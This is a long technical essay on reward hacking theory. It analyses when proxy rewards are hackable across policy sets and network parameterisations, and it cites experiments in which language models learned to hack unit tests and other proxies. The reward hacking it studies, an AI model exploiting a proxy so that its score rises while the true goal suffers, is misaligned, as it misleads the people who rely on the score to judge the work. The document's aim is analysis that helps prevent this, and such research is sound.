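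Skalse and colleagues first consider only policies whose return is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, since a good learning algorithm should not end up with a low-scoring policy and reversals among low scorers might therefore be ignored. However, mixing a little random behaviour into an optimal policy lowers its return only slightly, and every policy close to that mixture also has a near-optimal return. The set therefore contains an open patch for any positive $\varepsilon$. In the boat race, the policies (0.02, 0.02, 0.96) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) have proxy returns of 1.94 and 1.96, close to the maximum of 2, and true returns of −0.94 and −0.95. The proxy return rises while the true return falls, though almost all of the harm has already happened by this stage.

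They also consider nearly deterministic policies, which in every state give one action a probability of at least $\delta$, for some $\delta$ below 1. An agent that usually takes its preferred action and occasionally explores has such a policy. We can find an open patch of these policies by starting from a deterministic policy and letting the agent act at random with a small probability. (The published proof mistakenly requires this probability to be greater than $\delta$ instead of less than $1-\delta$.) With $\delta = 0.95$, the boat's policy can change from (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) to (0.97, 0.01, 0.02), which raises the proxy return from 0.99 to 1.01 and lowers the true return from 0.96 to 0.95.

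The theorem also applies to the set of all policies within a fixed distance of some base policy, however small the distance. This holds even if the base policy never takes some actions, because some nearby policies take every action occasionally. Keeping a policy close to a reference policy therefore does not make a hackable proxy unhackable, but it limits how much the true return can fall. If no action's probability may change by more than 0.01, the true return in the boat race can fall by at most 0.02.

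Finite policy sets and curves of policies generally contain no open patch, and the next section shows that unhackable proxies can exist on them.

The theorem's other assumptions are mild. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions, and every state must be reachable, though one can delete any unreachable states. The transition probabilities can be anything. Rewards must also be Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current step. This requirement matters more, because return is linear in visit counts only if every visit earns the same reward. A reward that gives a boat a point for only its first hit on each target breaks this rule, unless the state records which targets the boat has already hit.

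### What equivalence demands

If a useful proxy must be equivalent to the true reward, it matters how different two equivalent rewards can be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the three changes listed earlier (positive scaling, potential shaping, which is the safe form of shaping, and redistribution among next states) are the only ones that preserve the order of all policies. These include adding a constant to every reward, which is potential shaping with a constant $\Phi$.

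This leaves very little freedom in choosing a proxy for the boat race. A proxy is equivalent to the true reward if it rewards finishing more than exploiting and gives idling exactly the midpoint of those two rewards. Rewards of 5, 3 and 1 for finishing, idling and exploiting meet this condition. Rewards of 5, 3.1 and 1 keep the three actions in the right order but make the proxy hackable. An agent that finishes 51 percent of the time and exploits 49 percent of the time has a proxy return of 3.04 and a true return of 0.02. Switching to always idling raises the proxy return to 3.1 and lowers the true return to 0.

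Potential shaping comes from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They showed that any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling may lead to suboptimal policies unless one knows more about the environment. Skalse and Abate assume the environment is known, so their list also includes redistribution.

That extra freedom disappears when the environment changes. Suppose one action leads to a win or a loss with equal probability. The true reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, while the proxy reward is 0.5 for either. A second, safe action gets 0.6 under both rewards. The two rewards are equivalent here because the risky action averages 0.5 under each. If the chance of winning rises to 90 percent, the risky action becomes better than the safe one under the true reward but remains worse under the proxy.

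A proxy can be equivalent to the true reward in one environment and hackable in another. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the reward-learning methods it covers cannot rule this out.

Two rewards are either equivalent or not, so several researchers have looked for a way to measure how far from equivalent they are. Subtracting one table of rewards from the other does not work because, as the previous section explained, large numerical errors can be harmless and small ones can reverse the ranking. Skalse and colleagues designed STARC metrics (for "standardised reward comparison") to avoid this problem. A STARC metric first replaces each reward with a standard version, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution. It then rescales these versions to a common size and measures the distance between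 them.

One way to standardise a reward is to fix a policy, subtract the policy's value in the current state from each reward, add its discounted value in the next state, and average over the possible next states. In the boat race, with the equal-probability policy, this means subtracting the average reward. The true reward stays at (1, 0, −1) because its average is 0, and the proxy (1, 0, 2) becomes (0, −1, 1). When both are scaled to length 1, half the distance between them is about 0.87, where 0 means they rank policies in the same order and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order.

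Skalse and colleagues proved that STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, the most true return that could be lost by optimising the proxy. The loss must therefore be small when the distance is small, and a large loss is possible when the distance is large. EPIC, an earlier measure that ignores the environment's transition probabilities, gives neither bound.

### What "almost every" means

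"Almost every proxy" means all proxies except a set of lower dimension than the full space. A reward function is a table of $|S||A|$ numbers. Visit counts vary in only $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions, so the trivial rewards fill the remaining $|S|$. Any reward equivalent to the true one is a positive multiple of it plus a trivial reward, which adds one more dimension. With 10 states and 4 actions, the proxies form a 40-dimensional space, and the unhackable ones form an 11-dimensional set within it. In the boat race, the unhackable proxies fill half of a plane in three-dimensional space.

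A set with fewer dimensions than the space around it has no volume, so adding a little independent, continuously distributed noise to each entry of the true reward would produce a hackable proxy with probability 1. This describes accidental errors well, such as those in a reward learned from data, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". It is less relevant to a deliberately chosen proxy, because a designer who knows the true reward can shape or rescale it and stay within the 11 dimensions. The dimension count also doesn't measure how bad the reversals are.

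A typical pair of rewards disagrees much more than this. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures disagreement by projecting both rewards onto the space of visit counts and taking the angle between them. Two non-trivial rewards rank policies the same way exactly when this angle is zero. The angle divided by 180 degrees is the fraction of directions in which the two returns disagree. In the earlier boat race, the angle is 120 degrees. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* reports that almost all rewards are roughly at right angles to one another. For such a pair, about half of all small changes in visit counts raise one return and lower the other. Real proxies should be at a smaller angle to the true reward, since designers choose them to resemble what they want.

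The claim that almost every proxy is hackable has one exception, an environment with a single state and two actions. A policy is then a single number, the probability of the first action. Every non-trivial reward either increases or decreases with that probability, so a proxy ranks all policies either exactly as the true reward does or in the opposite order. If the boat could only finish or idle, any proxy that gave more reward for finishing would be equivalent to the true reward. Theorem 1 still holds, but the equivalent proxies make up half of the space of rewards.

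### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues infer from the theorem that reward functions must encode broad human values or risk being hacked. Rewarding a robot only for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, would be convenient because nobody would have to describe everything else that people care about. But if the true reward expresses people's broad values, the dishwashing reward is a proxy that is not equivalent to it, and the theorem implies that the pair is hackable.

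They suspect that encoding broad values may be intractable, so they suggest looking at alternatives to maximising a reward. These include imitation learning, in which the agent copies demonstrations, and constrained reinforcement learning, which limits some quantities while maximising another. They recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, and then validating the policy before deployment. They also caution against drawing strong conclusions, and noted in 2022 that engineers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

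The theorem applies to broad rewards as well as narrow ones. Suppose a team wrote a reward that covered everything people value but got one trade-off slightly wrong, like the boat proxy that gives 3.1 for idling instead of 3. That reward would also be hackable, and the definition would not distinguish it from a reward that covers only dishes. The broad reward may well be safer, but that depends on how much harm its reversals could do and how likely training is to find them.

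## Finite and thin sets of policies, where unhackable proxies exist

Theorem 1 applies only to policy sets with some volume, and a finite set has none. Suppose the toy boat has only three policies, which it cannot mix: always finish, always idle and always exploit. The true reward gives them 1, 0 and −1. A proxy that gives 1 for finishing and 0 for the other two is then unhackable with respect to the true reward. It ties idling with exploiting, although the true reward ranks idling higher, but it doesn't reverse the order of any two policies.

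Skalse and colleagues proved that such proxies exist very generally. Their Theorem 2 states that for any true reward and any finite set of policies containing at least two with different visit counts, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with respect to the true reward and not equivalent to it. The theorem covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, since that set is finite. The published statement is slightly too broad.

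### Turning the reward until two policies tie

The proof starts with the true reward and changes it gradually into its own negative. By the end, every strict ranking has flipped. Returns change continuously with the reward, so two policies can't swap places without tying on the way. Stop at the first moment when two policies that the true reward ranks differently have the same return. No ranking has reversed yet, so the reward at that moment is unhackable with the true one, and the new tie means that it is not equivalent. (If the true reward had ties of its own, some may have broken along the way, but unhackability allows that.)

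In the boat race, the true rewards for finishing, idling and exploiting are (1, 0, −1), in that order. As the last entry increases, idling and exploiting first tie at (1, 0, 0), the proxy described above. At (1, 0, 0.5), exploiting beats idling, so the proxy is hackable. The path can continue to (1, 0, 2), the proxy from the original example, and then move in a straight line to (−1, 0, 1), the negative of the true reward.

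The obvious route from a reward to its negative shrinks every entry to zero and out the other side. That route fails because the first tie comes at (0, 0, 0), where all the policies tie at once and the proxy is trivial. The proof therefore needs a path that goes around the trivial rewards. A reward $R$ is trivial on a policy set if, for every pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in it,

$$\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\big[F^{\pi}(s,a) - F^{\pi'}(s,a)\big] = 0.$$

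Each independent difference in visit counts adds one equation. In three-dimensional space, one equation describes a plane, and any path from one side to the other must pass through it. Two independent equations describe a line, which a path can go around. The same holds in higher dimensions, so the detour exists if the policy set has at least two independent differences.

### The missing condition

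A set of two policies has only one pair to compare. As the previous section noted, if the boat can only finish or idle, every non-trivial proxy ranks the two either as the true reward does or in the opposite order. The proxy that Theorem 2 is supposed to provide therefore cannot exist for this set.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* pointed this out in May 2026 and supplied the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The problem can also arise with more than two policies. For example, suppose three boats finish with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and otherwise idle. Return changes at a constant rate with the probability of finishing, so a reward that gives any two of these boats the same return gives all three the same return.

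The original proof counts the policies' visit-count vectors when it should count the differences between them. Skalse and colleagues observed that two policies with different visit counts give two linearly independent vectors, and concluded that the trivial rewards satisfy two independent equations. But a trivial reward only has to give the policies equal returns, which need not be zero, so two policies give only one equation. Three policies whose vectors are not on a line give two independent equations, and the rest of the proof then works unchanged. The paper that makes this correction calls it minor, and it is, since few policy sets of interest lie on a single line.

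The same paper reports that finite policy sets carry no matching guarantee for errors in an agent's model of its environment. In its counterexample, there are two states, the agent starts in each half the time, and each state has one action that earns 1 and another that earns 0. Of the three policies, one always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so only in the first state. The always-rewarded policy ranks first and the never-rewarded policy last whatever the transition probabilities are, because both starting states occur and the remaining policy earns some of the available reward but not all of it. The guarantee fails here only because all transition models give the same ranking and are therefore equivalent, which is the best possible case for safety.

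### Four policies and twelve rankings

Skalse and colleagues use an environment with two states, 0 and 1, to show how much freedom a finite set of policies leaves. At each step, the agent chooses which state to be in next. It starts in each state half the time, and the discount factor is 0.5. The four deterministic policies are to always go to state 0, always go to state 1, stay put, and alternate.

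The total discounted count is 2 for each policy. An agent that always goes to state 0 makes the move from 1 to 0 only if it starts in state 1, and then only once, at the first step, so the count for that move is 0.5. The remaining 1.5 goes to staying in state 0. The other rows of the table follow in the same way. The last column uses the paper's example reward, written as the matrix

$$R = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

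whose rows are the current state and whose columns are the next one.

| Policy | Stay in 0 (reward 0) | 0 to 1 (reward 3) | 1 to 0 (reward 2) | Stay in 1 (reward 1) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| always go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| alternate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Four policies can be put in 24 strict orders, but Skalse and colleagues found by computer search that rewards can produce only 12 of them. To see why, we can plot each policy by its visit counts for staying in state 0 and staying in state 1, since visit counts vary in only two dimensions here. Alternating is at (0, 0), always going to 0 is at (1.5, 0), staying put is at (1, 1), and always going to 1 is at (0, 1.5).

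A non-trivial reward gives an arrow in this plane, pointing in the direction in which return rises fastest. The ranking is the order of the four points along the arrow's direction. As the arrow rotates, the order changes only when the arrow is perpendicular to a line joining two of the points, where those two policies tie. The four points have six joining lines, no two of them parallel, and the arrow is perpendicular to each line twice in a full turn. The resulting twelve ties divide the circle into twelve sectors, with one strict ranking in each.

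The missing twelve rankings conflict with a fixed relation between the returns, which holds for every reward:

$$3\,J(\text{stay}) + J(\text{alternate}) = 2\,J(\text{go to 0}) + 2\,J(\text{go to 1}).$$

With the returns in the table, both sides equal 8. Staying put and alternating therefore can't both rank above the other two policies, or both rank below them, which rules out eight rankings. The uneven weights on the left rule out four more, such as the ranking with staying put first, going to 0 second, alternating third and going to 1 last.

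The example reward is on the border between two sectors. If staying in state 1 earned 1.2 instead of 1, the returns, in the order of the table, would be 1, 1.2, 3.3 and 5. If it earned 0.8, they would be 1, 0.8, 2.7 and 5. These two altered rewards are hackable with each other because they rank staying put and always going to 0 in opposite orders. The example reward gives both policies the same return, so it is a simplification of both altered rewards.

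Every sector has two borders, so every strict ranking has exactly two non-trivial simplifications. In the ranking from the 1.2 version, going to 0 is at the bottom, followed by staying put, going to 1, and alternating. A simplification can tie the bottom two or the top two, but not the middle two. If staying put and going to 1 had the same return, then by the relation above, the return of going to 0 would be exactly halfway between that return and the return of alternating. This would put going to 0 above staying put, but the ranking has it below. A simplification also cannot tie three policies and keep the fourth apart, because no three of the points are on a line.

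### When a reward has a simplification

The proxy from Theorem 2 may break ties in the true reward as well as create new ones. A simplification is harder to achieve because it has to keep every tie in the true reward. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a finite set of policies allows one.

Each tie that the proxy must preserve removes some freedom in choosing it. At least one degree of freedom always remains if the true reward is non-trivial, because multiplying every reward by the same number preserves all ties. But rescaling alone never gives a useful simplification, because a positive factor leaves the ranking unchanged, a negative one reverses it, and zero makes the reward trivial. The designer needs a second degree of freedom to move the reward continuously towards its negative without passing through zero. The reward at the first new tie on that path is the simplification.

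To state the test formally, sort the policies into groups $E_1, \dots, E_m$ with equal true returns. In each group pick one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of every member, which gives a set of difference vectors $Z_i$. Let $K$ be the number of linearly independent vectors in all the $Z_i$ together, and let $D$ be the number of linearly independent differences in visit counts across the entire policy set. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

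$$K \le D - 2.$$

On the boat's three deterministic policies, $D$ is 2 and the true reward has no ties, so $K$ is 0 and a simplification exists, such as (1, 0, 0). This proxy has a tie, which raises $K$ to 1, so only a trivial reward simplifies it further. The test also shows that equal rewards for the cleaning robot's three rooms have no useful simplification among rewards that add up room by room, because preserving the ties between single rooms forces the three rewards to stay equal.

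The published version has an error here too, because it uses the number of linearly independent visit-count vectors in place of $D$. That number is always one larger than $D$, since every policy's counts add up to the same positive total. In the two-state example, the reward with returns 1, 1, 3 and 5 has one tie, so $K$ is 1. The four visit-count vectors include three independent ones, and 1 is no more than 3 − 2, so the reward passes the published test for having a non-trivial simplification. But as we have seen, a further tie would make this reward trivial. The test gives the right answer with the correct value of $D$, which is 2. The published proof also works if its dimension is read as $D$.

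Corollary 3 needs the same correction as Theorem 2, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects only the theorem. According to Corollary 3, a reward has a non-trivial simplification whenever the set has at least two policies and no two of them tie. Without ties $K$ is 0, so the test requires $D$ to be at least 2. But $D$ is 1 for any set of two policies, and for any larger set whose visit counts are all on one line. A proxy that ties two policies in such a set ties all of them. The corollary holds once we exclude these sets.

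Ties are most restrictive when the tied policies differ in many ways. Suppose an agent can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, with no effect on reward, before going to one of several destinations. If the choice of side changes the visit counts in the same way for each destination, these ties together add only one to $K$. If each destination had its own kind of variation that left reward unchanged, each would add to $K$. Skalse and colleagues also suggest that a less diverse policy set leaves more room for simplification, but this seems doubtful as a general rule. For a given $K$, a smaller $D$ makes the test harder to pass, and a set of only two policies allows no useful simplification.

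### A line and a point

Some infinite sets of policies, such as curves, contain no open patch and so fall between finite sets and sets with volume. No general rule is known for these sets, and Skalse and colleagues call their account incomplete. They give two examples that use three deterministic policies, A, B and C. The true reward ranks A above B and B above C, while the proxy ranks A first and ties B with C. In the boat race, A, B and C can be finishing, idling and exploiting, and the proxy is again (1, 0, 0).

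Their example of a set that allows a simplification contains A and every mixture of B and C. The boat either always finishes or splits its time in some proportion between idling and exploiting. The true return is 1 for finishing and ranges from −1 to 0 for the mixtures. The proxy gives 1 for finishing and 0 for every mixture, so it assigns infinitely many policies the same value without reversing the order of any pair.

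Skalse and colleagues print the same formula for the contrasting example, in both the preprint and the conference version. Their figure caption shows that they meant a different set, with one policy X on the line from A to C and another policy Y on the line from A to B. In the boat race, let X finish 40 percent of the time and exploit 60 percent, and let Y finish 10 percent of the time and idle 90 percent.

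| Policy | True return | Return under (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| X: finish 0.4, exploit 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Y: finish 0.1, idle 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Switching from Y to X raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the proxy is hackable on this set.

No other imperfect proxy works there either, and an even thinner set is enough to show it. This set contains only the policy "always idle" and the line of mixtures between finishing and exploiting. Under the true reward, idling ties with the half-and-half mixture, beats every mixture that finishes less often and loses to every mixture that finishes more often. An unhackable proxy can't reverse any of these comparisons. Its return can't fall along the line from exploiting to finishing, because that would reverse the order of the mixtures themselves. If its return is constant along the line, idling must have that same return, and the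 proxy is trivial. If its return rises, it must tie idling with the half-and-half mixture, and then it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does.

So a thin set of policies does not guarantee that an unhackable proxy exists, since one line and one extra point can be as restrictive as the full set. In these examples, the result depends on whether the true return of the extra policy falls inside or outside the range of returns on the line. Finishing is better than every mixture of idling and exploiting, so a proxy can give all those mixtures the same return without becoming hackable. Idling's true return falls between those of exploiting and finishing, so the mixtures on either side of it determine its proxy return.

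### What the existence result is worth

Theorem 2 guarantees that some imperfect proxy is unhackable, but not that the designer's proxy is. The boat's original proxy, (1, 0, 2), is hackable even if the boat can only finish, idle or exploit. These three policies can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties. Four of these rankings are unhackable with respect to the true ranking: the true ranking itself, the two that tie two neighbouring policies, and the one that ties all three.

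A designer is also unlikely to find one of the new proxies by accident. In the two-state example, suppose the true reward ranks all four policies strictly, so that its arrow is inside a sector. The unhackable proxies that aren't equivalent to it, leaving aside trivial ones, are the two borders of that sector. These are two directions out of a whole circle, and a proxy with random errors would hit one of them with probability zero. It has a much better chance of landing inside the right sector, where it is equivalent to the true reward. This is a real advantage of finite sets, because with freely varying policies the equivalent proxies have no volume either. But the advantage comes from proxies that keep the whole ranking, and Theorem 2 is about the ones that don't. (If the true reward has ties, the picture is more favourable, since random errors may break a tie in either direction without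 reversing anything.)

Finding such a proxy on purpose requires knowing the true reward, because the proof starts from it. A designer who could write down the true reward could train on that instead. A simplification also isn't always simpler to write. The matrix with returns 1, 1, 3 and 5 has as many entries as the rewards it simplifies, and a designer who changed its last entry from 1 to 1.2 would specify one more preference without adding any entries.

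The proxy is also likely to be very close to the true reward in any environment of realistic size. With 10 states and 4 actions there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, deterministic policies. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, all returns are between 0 and 100, so policies next to each other in the ranking differ by less than 0.0001 on average. A small change to the reward will usually produce the first tie. The resulting proxy gives the same return to two policies that were almost equally good and reverses none of the other 550 billion or so comparisons. It satisfies the theorem, but it doesn't offer the kind of simplification a designer would want, such as rewarding a few important outcomes and ignoring the rest.

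Much cruder proxies can be unhackable on very small sets, but only because the guarantee covers so few policies. The two-policy set in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* contains only the reference policy and the optimal policy for a learned reward, so a proxy is unhackable there as long as it doesn't reverse the true reward's ranking of the two. This comparison is useful because it includes the policy that a designer would most like to deploy. But updating the learned reward can change its optimal policy, and the new pair would then need its own check.

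Finite sets also leave out the mixtures between their members. Once those mixtures are allowed, the proxy (1, 0, 0) becomes hackable, as do the cleaning robot's proxies. To rely on Theorem 2, a designer would have to know that the system can't produce such mixtures, or at least can't produce any that the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

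## Whether the theorem covers the policies a neural network can represent

Theorem 1 applies to the set of all policies, but a network can produce only some of them. The question of whether a proxy is hackable can therefore have different answers for three sets:

- all policies, meaning every way of assigning action probabilities to states;
- representable policies, which some setting of a given network's parameters produces;
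- reachable policies, which a given training run produces with non-negligible probability from its starting point, data and reward.

The representable policies are a subset of all policies, and the reachable policies are a subset of the representable ones. Removing policies can remove reversed pairs but cannot add any, so a proxy that is hackable over one of these sets may be unhackable over a smaller one. The next section covers the reachable policies, which depend on training.

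### Counting parameters

Theorem 1 requires an open patch, in which all of a policy's $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers can vary independently. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and an unrestricted policy could assign different next-token probabilities after each one.

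No network has anywhere near that many parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, has about 7.6 billion. That is too few even for two-token answers to a single prompt, where a policy with this vocabulary has about 10 billion free numbers. The first token has one context, the second has 100,000 possible contexts, and the policy has about 100,000 free numbers for each context.

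The representable policies therefore form a surface with at most as many dimensions as the network has parameters. (The functions that make up a neural network are too smooth to fill a higher-dimensional space the way a sufficiently jagged curve can fill a square.) A surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it has no volume and contains no open patch of that space, so Theorem 1 does not apply to large language models.

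Measurements suggest that real models are even more constrained than this count implies. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranges a model's logits, the scores it converts into token probabilities, in a matrix whose rows are possible beginnings of a text and whose columns are possible continuations. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on the finding that for many modern models this matrix is close to a low-rank matrix, which can be described with far fewer numbers. This is weaker evidence than the parameter count, because the set of policies close to a thin surface has volume even though the surface itself has none.

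The theorem applies to a softmax policy stored as a table with one adjustable preference for each state and action. Such a table can represent any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and these policies form an open set. A network in a small environment may be just as flexible. With 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has only 30 free numbers, and a modest network can usually set them all independently.

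### A gradient test for hackability

A policy set without an open patch is not necessarily safe. It only means that this particular proof of hackability does not work.

The proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is more useful here because it uses small changes around a single policy. It compares the gradients of the two returns, which give the directions in which each return rises fastest. By the paper's Lemma 2, an open set of policies contains a reversed pair if, at some policy in the set, a direction raises one return and lowers the other. The pair consists of the policies a short step forwards and a short step backwards along that direction.

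Such a direction exists whenever both gradients are nonzero and do not point exactly the same way. Lemma 3 shows that if the gradients point the same way wherever both are nonzero, and neither reward is trivial, then the two rewards are equivalent. Together the lemmas give Theorem 1.

The paper states these lemmas for action probabilities and does not apply them to network parameters, but the argument for Lemma 2 carries over. Let $g$ and $g_{\text{proxy}}$ be the gradients of the true and proxy returns with respect to a network's parameters $\theta$. Suppose both are nonzero and the angle $\varphi$ between them is not zero. Take the direction

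$$v = \frac{g_{\text{proxy}}}{\|g_{\text{proxy}}\|} - \frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

The rates at which the two returns change along $v$ are

$$g_{\text{proxy}} \cdot v = \|g_{\text{proxy}}\|(1-\cos\varphi) > 0, \qquad g \cdot v = -\|g\|(1-\cos\varphi) < 0.$$

For a small enough $\varepsilon$, moving the parameters from $\theta - \varepsilon v$ to $\theta + \varepsilon v$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Both settings give representable policies, so the rewards are hackable on the representable set. A proxy is unhackable there only if the gradients of the two returns point the same way at every parameter setting where both are nonzero.

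A version of the boat race illustrates this on a thin set. Suppose the boat enters a random one of 1,000 races and can finish, idle or exploit in each, with the same rewards as before. An unrestricted policy has 2,000 free parameters. Suppose the network ignores which race it is in and has only two parameters, a preference for finishing and a preference for exploiting, with the preference for idling fixed at zero. Its policies form a two-dimensional surface in a 2,000-dimensional space, so Theorem 1 does not apply.

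When both preferences are zero, the gradient of the true return is (1/3, −1/3) and the gradient of the proxy return is (0, 1/3). The two gradients point in different directions, so the rewards are hackable. For instance, raising the preference for exploiting from 0 to 0.1 has the same effect as the single training step in the first section, which raised the proxy return and lowered the true return.

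The condition is extremely hard to meet when a network has billions of parameters. If the gradients differ in direction by one degree at a single parameter setting, the proxy is hackable. Rewards that are equivalent over all policies always meet the condition, because one return is then a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Other rewards can meet it if some of the network's parameters are redundant. For example, two parameters that affect the policy only through their sum count as one. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of independent ways the network can change its policy, which is presumably still very large for a large language model.

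Experiments confirm that language models can represent policies that exploit a proxy. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task where the proxy checks whether a program's tests pass and the true reward checks whether the mathematics is correct. Open-weight models learned to hack the tests when as little as 1 percent of their fine-tuning examples contained such hacks.

### Why a single parameter can be safe

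With one parameter, a gradient is a single number, so two nonzero gradients point the same way whenever they have the same sign. Quite different rewards can produce gradients with the same sign.

Whether a one-parameter family of policies is safe depends on which parameter the network can adjust. Suppose the boat's network can adjust only the probability $x$ of finishing, and when the boat does not finish, it idles nine times out of ten and exploits the rest. The true return is then $1.1x - 0.1$ and the proxy return is $0.8x + 0.2$. Both rise with $x$, so the rewards are equivalent on this family. If the network can instead adjust only the probability of exploiting, and the boat otherwise finishes or idles with equal probability, the true return falls and the proxy return rises as exploiting becomes more likely.

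*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* plots similar cases for errors in an agent's model of its environment. An agent in a three-state environment takes one of its two actions with the same probability $\theta$ in every state. Blending the true transition probabilities with 30 percent uniform noise leaves the ranking of these policies unchanged. A search over random transition models found one that reverses the ranking and another whose gradient has the wrong sign only when $\theta$ is below about 0.3.

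Best-of-$n$ sampling is a one-parameter family of policies used in practice. It draws $n$ answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, the true return either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or reverses exactly once. The proxy return always rises with $n$, so the pair is unhackable on this family if the true return never falls. The theorem allows this safe case, although it is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

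For a made-up example, suppose proxy scores $u$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an answer's true value is $u - u^{10}$. True quality then follows the proxy for most answers but collapses near the top. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the expected true value is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+10}.$$

The true return is 0.41 for a single answer, 0.52 for the best of three, and 0.41 again for the best of ten, while the proxy return rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.91. The rewards are unhackable if $n$, the number of answers sampled, can only be 1, 2 or 3, and hackable if it can go higher.

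But gradients with matching signs do not guarantee safety, because the argument for Lemma 3 does not carry over to arbitrary families. Suppose that as a single parameter increases, the boat's policy changes from finishing 30 percent of the time and otherwise idling, to always idling, and then to finishing 30 percent of the time, idling 50 percent and exploiting 20 percent. The proxy and true returns both fall during the first half of this path and rise during the second. From start to end, however, the proxy return rises from 0.3 to 0.7 while the true return falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

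If the gradients of the true and proxy returns always point the same way, the proxy is unhackable when policies vary freely, but it may be hackable when they are limited to those a network can represent. Among freely varying policies that take every action with positive probability, those with the same true return form one connected set, and the proxy return is constant along any path within it. Restricting the policies can break this set into separate pieces with different proxy returns. Gradients that point in different directions still prove hackability for network parameters.

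### Finite precision

A computer stores each parameter with a limited number of bits, so a network can represent only finitely many policies. Theorem 2, the existence result for finite policy sets, therefore almost certainly applies. But as the previous section noted, it does not guarantee that the proxy in use is unhackable.

Rounding is also unlikely to remove every reversed pair. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 7.6 billion parameters has up to about $2^{120{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings, and a reversed pair stays reversed unless rounding changes the returns by more than the gaps between them. In the 1,000-race example, a common 16-bit format stores a preference of 0.1 as about 0.1001, which has almost no effect on either return. Rounding could make a proxy unhackable if all its reversals were tiny, but tiny reversals would do little harm.

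### Low-rank fine-tuning

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting either the possible policies or the optimisation, unless one avoids optimising rewards altogether. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to train only a small part of a network. It freezes the original weight matrices, adds to each one the product of two much thinner matrices, and trains only the thinner ones.

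Low-rank training still leaves a lot of freedom. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, note that LoRA at its smallest setting trains about 3 million parameters of Llama3-8B. A proxy's gradient would need to match the true reward's gradient in all of those dimensions. Low-rank changes can also produce exploits. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes training one LoRA adapter on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions to compare the resulting models.

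Morris and colleagues developed a method that trains far fewer parameters, as few as one. With reinforcement learning on 13 parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, rose from 76 to 91 percent. With 120 parameters it reached 95 percent, and training a single parameter improved accuracy by about 4 percent. They rewarded correct answers and did not test for reward hacking, but their results show that training very few parameters can change a model's behaviour considerably. A proxy could easily be hackable over 13 parameters, since its gradient would still have to match the true reward's in 13 dimensions to rule hacking out.

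Training fewer parameters may nonetheless reduce the damage from reward hacking. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that translates planning problems into a formal language for a solver program. The proxy is whether the solver succeeds, and the true reward is whether the translation is faithful. The paper defines a "reward-hacking gradient" as the gradient of the training objective minus a positive multiple of the gradient of correctness. Its length is the largest gain in the objective per unit step that correctness does not explain. If its components are random, independent and of similar size, this length grows with the square root of the number of trainable parameters.

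On that assumption, cutting the trainable parameters from 8 billion to 3 million would shrink the largest unexplained gain by a factor of about 50. A gain that correctness does not explain can occur while correctness is also rising, so this measure differs from hackability. Zhang and colleagues used the result to compare two designs: one with separate models for writing, judging and repairing translations, and one with a single model that shares most of its parameters across the three roles. They conclude that sharing reduces the opportunities for hacking but does not eliminate them. In their tests, the solver succeeded on 70.8 percent of the trained system's attempts, but only 66.3 percent of attempts were both successful and faithful.

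The random-gradient assumption may not hold for low-rank training. If a gradient were spread evenly over 7.6 billion dimensions, its component in any 13 of them would typically have about 0.004 percent of its length, yet training 13 parameters gave most of the improvement on GSM8K. The comparison is loose because the theorem concerns one small step and the experiment a whole training run. Still, useful changes seem to be concentrated in a few directions, and changes that lead to exploits could be too.

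### Limits on divergence

Theorem 1 showed that a hackable proxy remains hackable when freely varying policies are kept close to a reference policy. The same is usually true of a network's policies. Designers typically measure closeness by KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero at the reference policy's parameters and changes continuously around them, so any limit above zero allows all sufficiently small parameter changes. The gradient test still applies to these changes.

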